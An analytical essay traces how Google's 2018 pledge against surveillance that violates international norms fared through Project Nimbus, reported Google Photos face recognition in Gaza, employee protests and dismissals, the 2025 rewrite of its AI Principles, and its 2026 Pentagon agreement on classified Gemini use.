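The Post had already reported, in January 2025, that Google employees rushed to give Israel's military more AI after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. According to the leaked documents, summarised in Middle East Eye's *Google facilitated AI tools for Israeli military during war on Gaza*, an employee in the cloud division escalated the defence ministry's requests for more access to Vertex, a service that applies AI to a customer's own data, and warned that Google might otherwise lose business to Amazon. Further requests followed in the spring and summer of 2024. That November, an employee requested access to Gemini for the military so that the military could build an assistant to process documents and audio, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly made sure Israel's military had access to its AI tools*.

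These requests most likely fell under Nimbus, the contract through which the ministry was buying Google's cloud services, though the published accounts don't trace each request to it. The documents also don't show what the ministry did with the tools. It could have used Vertex to sort intercepted messages or to forecast demand for spare parts, and the audio could have been tapped phone calls or recordings of meetings. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that the ministry used the tools for surveillance, let alone that it violated international norms. The Jerusalem Post also quoted Gaby Portnoy, head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, as saying in 2024 that "phenomenal things are happening during the fighting" thanks to Nimbus. Portnoy declined to elaborate, and the remark may not concern Google's services, since Amazon also supplies Nimbus.

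The documents are more damaging to Google's usual defence that Nimbus is "not directed at" sensitive military work. Staff knew that the customer was the defence ministry, in wartime, and argued on its behalf. The warning about Amazon also implies that someone at Google had to approve the extra access. The company therefore had chances to ask what the access was for, even if it could not see the ministry's files. Perhaps the approvals concerned only computing capacity, and the contract would have limited what Google could do with an unwelcome answer, but the worry recorded in the documents is about losing a customer.

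### Google Photos in Gaza

The New York Times reported in March 2024 that Israeli military intelligence was running a face recognition programme in Gaza. It used Google Photos, a free photo storage service, together with software from the Israeli company Corsight. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF enhances wartime surveillance, deploys facial recognition in Gaza* reported that the programme began as a search for Israeli hostages and then widened to anyone with ties to Hamas. Three security officials disclosed it because they thought it misused time and resources. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, wrote that the programme identified Palestinians at military checkpoints and picked faces out of crowds and grainy drone footage.

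Of the three cases, this one has the best evidence of surveillance that violated international norms. The programme scanned civilians as they fled or looked for food, and it made mistakes. The poet Mosab Abu Toha told the Times that soldiers arrested and beat him after the system flagged him, then called it a "mistake". Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch told The Intercept that such surveillance undermines rights to privacy, non-discrimination, expression and assembly. A search that covers everyone at a checkpoint is hard to call proportionate, though Israel might argue that an army may search for fighters and hostages. The evidence still rests largely on anonymous officials, and it does not separate Google Photos' errors from Corsight's.

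Google's part in this case is much weaker. Photos is a free consumer product, so the case did not involve Nimbus, and Engadget's *Israel’s military reportedly used Google Photos to identify civilians in Gaza* found no sign of direct collaboration with the company. A Google spokesperson told The Intercept that Photos groups similar faces and "does not provide identities for unknown people". That is accurate, but a user can supply the identities. An officer can label a photograph of a known suspect, and the software can then find the same face in other pictures. Google barred customers from adding faces to its celebrity recognition tool, but the Photos feature is designed for users to add and label faces.

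It is fairer to judge Google's compliance with the clause by what it did after learning of the reported use of Photos than by the use itself. Read literally, the clause could cover a public consumer product like Photos, because Google designs and runs it and the clause has no exception for tools with innocent purposes. But Google would then have broken its promise whenever a stranger misused any of its products, which can't be what it promised. Google knew of the reported use from March 2024, and continuing to run the service for those accounts after that would come close to deploying it for surveillance. Google had more freedom to act here than under Nimbus, since its own rules for Photos prohibit activities that cause "serious and immediate harm". The spokesperson declined to say how the reported use fitted that rule, and it is not publicly known whether Google looked for the accounts.

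In September 2024, the Electronic Frontier Foundation wrote to Google's head of human rights, Alexandria Walden, to ask how the company was meeting its commitment. The letter (EFF, 2024) cited the surveillance clause, along with reports that Israeli officials considered Google's cloud critical to surveillance in Gaza, including surveillance of civilians.

### From the open letter to the sit-ins

Employees had been raising concerns about surveillance since the year Google signed the Nimbus contract. On 12 October 2021, the Guardian published an open letter from anonymous workers at Google and Amazon. The Media Line's *Google, Amazon Employees Call to Cancel Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* reported their demand that both companies leave Nimbus and cut all ties with the Israeli military. Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel* reported that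 the letter warned of "further surveillance of and unlawful data collection on Palestinians" and had more than 90 signatures from Google and 300 from Amazon. Maktoob Media quoted the letter's complaint about a pattern of "avoidance of oversight". The surveillance clause in the 2018 pledge applied only to Google, so a letter addressed to both companies could hardly have relied on it.

More than 40 outside groups, including Jewish Voice for Peace and MPower Change, launched the No Tech for Apartheid campaign the next day. In a statement carried by Common Dreams (2021), they demanded that the companies end the contract and argued that Nimbus would enable more surveillance of Palestinians. By July 2022, almost 40,000 people had sent petitions to the companies' executives, according to the Tech Workers Coalition's *Workers Against Project Nimbus Calling to Community* (2022).

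Google workers wrote again on 18 October 2023, eleven days after the Hamas attack. In *Workers Call on Google Leadership to Drop Nimbus* (2023), they accused the company of complicity in "mass surveillance" and asked Sundar Pichai and Thomas Kurian to cancel the contract and publicly condemn what they called a genocide. They noted that over 1,100 Google workers had signed a petition in 2021, and complained that the leadership had ignored them each time. They did not cite the AI Principles. They objected to doing any business with the Israeli state, so a pledge that allowed lawful surveillance would not have satisfied them. Others in the campaign did invoke the principles. Ariel Koren, who said Google had forced her out in 2022 for protesting, told The Intercept that the principles "hold no bearing or weight in Google Cloud's business decisions".

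In March 2024, an engineer interrupted a speech in New York by Google's managing director in Israel and shouted a refusal to build technology that "powers genocide, apartheid, or surveillance" (The Jerusalem Post, *'Free Palestine!'*). Google fired the engineer. On 16 April, employees occupied parts of Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, has his office. *Sundar Pichai fires 28 Google workers for staging sit-in protest* (Alba and Love, 2024) described a sit-in of nearly ten hours that ended with nine arrests for trespassing. Google dismissed 28 people the next day.

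The campaign said Google dismissed about 20 more workers within a week, bringing the total to more than 50. The Times of Israel's *Google fires more workers for ‘disruptive’ protests over contract with Israel* (2024) reported that Google confirmed the second round but gave no number. The campaign said that some of those dismissed were bystanders. Google responded that each had been "personally and definitively involved in disruptive activity inside our buildings". Axios' *Google fires more employees over protest of cloud contract with Israel* (2024) quoted a memo in which Pichai told staff that "this is a business". Google also repeated its usual defence of Nimbus.

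The workers took their case to the National Labor Relations Board, the American agency that handles unfair treatment of employees who act together. They argued that the protest was "directly and explicitly connected to their terms and conditions of work", Newsday reported. The law protects collective action over working conditions, so the workers had to show that what a customer does with their product is such a condition. Google's pledge gave them no separate right to object. Google told HR Dive that it was "confident" in its position. The NLRB docket, *Google, LLC* (2024), still listed the case as open in April 2025.

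### DeepMind and the wording of the clause

The protest that relied most directly on the clause came from employees of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Nearly 200 of them, about 5 per cent of its staff, signed a letter dated 16 May 2024, which TIME obtained. They asked the laboratory's leaders to investigate whether militaries and weapons makers were using Google Cloud, end military access to DeepMind's technology, and create a new body to prevent such use in future. The letter said it was not about any particular conflict. It pointed out that Google's defence of Nimbus did not deny that the company's technology "enables surveillance violating internationally accepted norms".

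DeepMind's staff could appeal to a promise older than the 2018 pledge. When Google bought the laboratory in 2014, DeepMind's founders obtained a commitment that their technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes. As TIME described it, that commitment had no exception for surveillance that respected international norms. The AI Principles later replaced the ethics board that was meant to govern the technology, leaving DeepMind with a weaker rule on surveillance than the one it had started with.

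Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, answered the letter at a staff meeting in June. She said that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Google's terms of service and acceptable use policy legally bound cloud customers. Her first assurance covered DeepMind's own conduct, although the signatories had asked about Google's customers, and Israel's contract reportedly overrode the terms and policy she cited. Three months after the letter circulated, Google had met none of its demands, according to four people who spoke to TIME. In mid-2024, according to Engadget, more than 100 employees, including managers and members of a human rights group, also asked Google to review Nimbus but received no reply.

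After Google deleted the clause in February 2025, a DeepMind engineer in London helped organise a petition to restore it, which several hundred colleagues signed. The engineer also handed out flyers that read "Is your paycheck worth this?", NDTV reported. Google later dismissed the engineer. Computer Weekly gives the date as September 2025, while *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower*, a statement by Foxglove, the campaign group supporting the engineer's case, gives it as October.

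In 2026 the engineer brought a claim in a British employment tribunal for unfair dismissal, discrimination on grounds of belief and mistreatment of a whistleblower. The whistleblowing claim concerns Google's alleged failure to meet a legal duty to prevent genocide. The removal of the pledge could not have supported this claim alone, because British law protects people who report breaches of legal obligations and the AI Principles were voluntary. It is doubtful that the duty to prevent genocide can bind Google, since international law places it mainly on states, but a whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief that there was a breach. Google replied that the engineer's account "does not accurately reflect the facts" and that it would not dismiss anyone for sharing opinions within its policies.

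### Why Nimbus outlasted the protests

The protests did not end the contract or, as far as is known, change its terms. Requests to give Israel's military more AI continued for months after the sit-ins. In 2018, by contrast, employees stopped Google's work on Project Maven within months.

The difference arose partly because far fewer employees signed the petition against Nimbus than the one against Maven. A Google researcher told Fortune (2026) that internal pressure had become harder to organise as automation reduced headcounts across the industry. The contracts probably mattered more. Google only had to let the Maven contract lapse, but under the reported terms of the Nimbus contract, it would have had to breach the contract to leave in 2024, even if the protesters had persuaded its executives.

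The protests drew some on-the-record answers, such as Ibrahim's, and led to more formal organising. In May 2026 DeepMind's British staff asked Google to recognise two unions, after 98 per cent of the Communication Workers Union's members there voted in favour. Fortune (2026) reported that the wider campaign includes "research strikes", in which employees would abstain from work on core products such as Gemini.

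Google also made one concession on speech. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who resigned in October 2026 over the company's American and Israeli military contracts, had posted news articles about Nimbus in internal channels. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that articles containing the word "genocide" were removed for breaking a rule on aggressive language. Liguori then spoke publicly despite a lifetime agreement not to disparage Google. In early November an executive told British staff that the company would not enforce that clause against people who criticise it after leaving. As reported, the concession covers criticism but not the release of internal documents, on which both the SEC complaint and the January 2025 report depended.

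## The deletion of the clause in 2025 and what replaced it

On 4 February 2025 Google rewrote its AI Principles and removed the whole list of applications it would not pursue. The new version does not prohibit any specific use, and it does not mention surveillance or weapons. Pichai's 2018 post stayed online under a notice that Google had "made updates" and that the latest text was elsewhere.

### The two texts compared

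Two passages in the new document are relevant to surveillance. In the first, Google commits to developing and deploying AI where "the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". In the second, it promises human oversight, due diligence and ways of gathering feedback to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility and "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

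Both passages reuse language from 2018. The benefits test closely follows the first of the seven original objectives, which was about social benefit. The ban on technologies likely to cause overall harm also included a similar test. The phrase about international law came from the ban on technologies whose purpose conflicts with that law. Google deleted the bans on weapons and surveillance without replacing them with anything specific.

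The surveillance clause ruled out a specific use, so a critic who knew what Google had built and how a customer used it could argue that Google had broken its pledge. The new promise concerns how Google makes decisions. Google could keep this promise and still sell a system that turned out to violate human rights, as long as suitable checks existed and its staff applied them in good faith. A critic would have to see Google's review of the system to prove a breach, and Google publishes few of its reviews.

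The benefits test now also covers surveillance that violates international norms, which the 2018 clause had ruled out regardless of its benefits. Courts normally do some weighing in privacy cases, and may consider whether an intrusion is proportionate to a legitimate aim. Google's test is looser because it counts "overall" benefits, which could include commercial or scientific ones, and does not require the company to consider whether a less intrusive method would work.

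The new wording is better in one respect, because "international law and human rights" is a more definite standard than "internationally accepted norms" and plainly includes the treaty right to privacy. But Google lists it alongside "user goals" without saying which takes priority, and the two can conflict when the user is an intelligence agency.

Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the checks. Experts review AI products before launch, a forum at Google DeepMind approves the release of new models, and Google looks for signs of misuse of its "consumer products" after launch. These checks could easily miss the sale of an existing model to a new government customer such as an army, because the sale is not a product launch and an army is not a consumer.

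### Google's reasons

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained the revision in Google's *Responsible AI*, a blog post mainly about the company's annual report. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 to become DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

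They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and that the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies had since published their own frameworks. They described a global competition for AI leadership "within an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape". They argued that democracies should lead it, and that companies that share democratic values should work with governments on AI that "supports national security". Google would assess the benefits and risks of each piece of work and consider whether it required "bespoke" development or relied on widely available technology. They added that Google's terms of use still prohibited illegal use.

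They did not mention that Google had removed the bans. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred it to the same post, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

Kent Walker, the head of global affairs, was more direct at an all-staff meeting that month. He told employees that some of the strict prohibitions in the first version did not suit the more nuanced conversations Google was now having, thereby conceding that the prohibitions were the problem. His complaint is an odd one to make about the surveillance clause, because Google had defended the looseness of the 2018 principles as a source of flexibility.

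Hassabis gave further reasons ten days after the change, in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He said that capable models were now available from many suppliers and that "Western democratic values are under threat", so Google was "duty bound" to help where it was uniquely able to. He gave defences against cyberattacks and biological attacks as examples.

These are serious reasons for working with governments, but they do not explain why Google had to delete the surveillance clause. Pichai had expressly allowed cybersecurity work in 2018, and the clause barred only surveillance that violated international norms, so it would rarely have affected work for a democracy that respects human rights. The argument about availability is better, because Google's refusal achieves less when a customer can get a similar model elsewhere. But the 2018 principles already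 included availability as a factor, and Google had chosen not to apply it to the bans. Perhaps the unstated reason was that nobody had settled what the norms were, so people kept arguing about the clause over every intelligence contract. Google could have addressed that by defining the norms.

### The objections

Amnesty International and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, objected within two days. In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), EPIC complained of "imprecise commitments" and quoted the blog post's line about AI that "protects people, promotes global growth, and supports national security". The principles themselves are somewhat more specific, but the complaint still holds because a reader can't tell from them which surveillance systems Google would turn down.

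Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher at Amnesty International, said the decision enabled Google to sell products that power mass surveillance. In Amnesty's *Google's Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025), he asked the company to restore its commitment and governments to introduce binding rules, calling self-regulation by technology companies a "facade". The two requests are in tension, because if self-regulation is a facade, restoring the pledge would not achieve much, though critics could still cite it while there is no law.

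On 19 February, three US senators, Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch, sent Pichai a letter with seven questions (Office of Senator Markey, 2025). They asked for the rationale for the change and a detailed account of how Google would carry out the promised oversight and due diligence. They also asked whether Google had any AI product that "could be used for surveillance purposes in violation of internationally accepted norms". Google does, since almost any image or language model could be used that way. Finally, they asked Google to commit to consulting workers, experts and affected communities before developing anything that conflicted with the 2018 principles. They gave Google until 7 March to answer.

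Shareholders also submitted a proposal on surveillance in 2025, which Alphabet's board opposed, citing the AI Principles. If the board meant the revised version, that text no longer mentioned surveillance and contained only general promises of due diligence and respect for human rights. Other shareholders could hardly have overruled the board, because Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes.

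### Had nothing changed?

In April 2025 Hassabis told Perrigo that "nothing's changed about our principles" (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, 2025). He said the fundamental point had always been that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm, and that respect for international law and human rights was "all still in there".

The last remark is accurate, since the phrase remains. The 2018 text also had the benefits test, in its first objective and in its ban on overall harm. But Google stated the surveillance and weapons bans separately, without that test, so until it removed the surveillance ban in 2025, it ruled out surveillance that violated international norms whatever the benefits.

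Alex Turner, a research scientist who later left Google DeepMind, objected more sharply. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) argued that Hassabis could not maintain that nothing had changed, because he had co-signed the post announcing the revision. Turner added that a promise to weigh each case as it arises is not a principle, because a principle is something "you commit to in advance". The first criticism is a little unfair to Hassabis, who had acknowledged in the same answer that "we've updated things recently" and probably meant that the company's values were the same. He may be right about the values, but outsiders could hold Google only to its written principles, which had changed.

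### The Pentagon agreement of April 2026

In July 2025, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each signed a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million to build AI prototypes for uses that included military intelligence, according to contract papers obtained for *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). The Pentagon then pressed its suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. OpenAI and xAI signed, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk.

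In late April 2026 The Information reported that Google had also signed an agreement letting the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". In September The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release the contract, so its terms are known only from press reports.

In the one passage on surveillance that those reports quote, the parties agree that the system is not meant for "domestic mass surveillance" or autonomous weapons, and that it "should not be used for" either "without appropriate human oversight and control". They also agree that Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions, and Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. The surveillance passage was apparently Google's idea, since a person with direct knowledge told The Information during the negotiations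 that Google had proposed such language. It is unclear whether Google asked for something firmer than "should not".

| | Surveillance clause, 2018 | Pentagon agreement, 2026 (as reported) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose surveillance | Any customer's, of anyone, anywhere | Domestic mass surveillance only |
| What standard | "Internationally accepted norms" | Any lawful purpose, with "appropriate" human oversight |
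| Who judges | Google's own reviewers | The US government |
| Whether it binds | A voluntary promise about Google's conduct | A statement of what the Pentagon "should not" do |

The passage in the agreement covers only "domestic" surveillance, so it excludes most of what the 2018 clause was about. American military intelligence mainly watches foreigners, and the clause would have required Google to ask whether that surveillance met international norms. The passage has no such requirement, and it also leaves out targeted surveillance, however arbitrary.

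Even inside the United States, "lawful" is a weak limit. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites legal experts who say the government may buy people's data from commercial brokers and have AI assemble it, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance of Americans. The qualification about human oversight may weaken the limit further, because it seems to apply to surveillance as well as to weapons. The Pentagon could then conduct domestic mass surveillance as long as somebody supervised it appropriately, and the passage as reported does not define "appropriate".

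Google gave up almost all of its power to judge how the Pentagon uses its AI under their classified deal. The deal's reported wording denies Google a veto over "lawful" decisions, which in theory lets it object to unlawful ones. But classified networks are cut off from the public internet, so Google cannot see the queries, the answers or the decisions that follow, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. Google's staff had foreseen a similar problem with Project Nimbus.

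The comparison is more even on enforcement. Nobody outside Google could enforce the 2018 clause, and the Nimbus contract did not include the principles. In 2026 Google did get its limits into a contract, but experts told Nolan that the wording imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, read the terms as instead obliging Google to remove technical safeguards that prevent the government from doing something lawful. He thought OpenAI's contract did seem to guarantee against some kinds of domestic mass surveillance, but OpenAI had published only a small part of it, and other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

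Google defended the limits as a shared standard. In Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, a spokesperson said the company remained committed to "the private and public sector consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight. Management also told staff that supplying commercial models through an API, on industry-standard terms, was a responsible way to support national security. There was a consensus in the sense that most large suppliers had accepted similar terms. But this defence describes what Google hopes the Pentagon will do. It does not address the criticism that Google can neither see nor stop it if the Pentagon does something else.

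The revised principles can still lead Google to refuse work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice control for drone swarms, after its proposal had succeeded in an early round. Google cited a lack of "resourcing", but records seen by Bloomberg show that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google would not build a system to command drones but would supply a general model without knowing its use, which fits the distinction Hassabis and Manyika had drawn between bespoke and general-purpose work. That distinction gives little protection against surveillance, because an agency with a large store of data may need only a good general model to search it.

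### The letters and the resignations

Google's staff wrote two letters, whose published signatory counts are easy to confuse. In late February, Turner organised a petition from about 250 employees of Google DeepMind and Google's research division. It asked Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, to stop any deal that crossed "basic red lines" on surveillance and weapons. In April, a larger group wrote to Pichai and asked Google to refuse all classified work, because they believed nothing else could guarantee that the company avoided such harms.

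The best estimate is that the April letter had about 600 signatures when Google made the deal. The Next Web counted more than 580 the day before Google confirmed it, including those of over 20 directors and vice-presidents. Nolan gave close to 600, and Turner, who signed the letter, gave more than 600. People evidently kept signing, but the only source for the later total of about 1,000 is a DeepMind researcher who spoke anonymously to Nolan in early May. Adding the signatures on the two letters together would probably count many people twice.

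Google did not change its position. It told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military, but did not explicitly acknowledge the agreement. The DeepMind researcher said many colleagues had not heard of the agreement. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Project Maven, said Google had since shut down many of the internal mailing lists and the internal social network that employees had used to organise.

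Turner had also tried to offer management an alternative, in a 25-page proposal. It included a rule that Google's AI must not turn bulk data into intelligence on individuals who were not already identified subjects of investigation. The rule protected people of every nationality and required any analysis of an individual to be proportionate. A government that insisted on "all lawful use" would have to show Google the legal memoranda behind its plans, and a panel of senior staff would advise on contracts. These terms would have clarified much of what was vague in the 2018 clause. By Turner's account, Hassabis passed the proposal to two senior policy staff, who never gave an assessment. Turner concedes that readers cannot check the essay's descriptions of private conversations. Turner also concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected the terms, in which case the proposal's value would have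 been to give Google a definite reason to refuse a deal.

Turner left on 9 June 2026, without another job, because Google had signed an agreement to supply its models with no binding limit on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. After that, "I just couldn't do any more work," Turner wrote in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Turner concluded that society cannot rely on principled individuals and needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation.

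On the day the deal became public, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at DeepMind, was "speechless" that Google would let the military use its models for classified tasks and wondered how to carry on working, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. René Mayrhofer, a leader of Android security, resigned in June. According to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’*, Mayrhofer objected to the Pentagon agreement and to top management making such decisions without internal debate.

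Dean left in August to found a start-up. Turner, who had urged Dean to threaten resignation over the deal, welcomed the departure but acknowledged that no public information connects it to the deal. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) noted that the leadership changes followed growing protest from DeepMind's staff. Google was also losing researchers to competitors and was months late with its next Gemini model, a delay that some company sources blamed partly on low morale.

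Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer who resigned in October, had stopped working the day after the agreement became public, using sick leave and holiday. Liguori had joined in 2023 to work on AI for routing electricity through the grid. According to Biddle, Liguori objected to helping a company whose technology would kill people and make it easier to escalate the brutality of war. In a farewell letter, Liguori told colleagues that racing to deploy AI agents in present conditions would be "a net evil", which is a reason to stop under Google's own benefits test.
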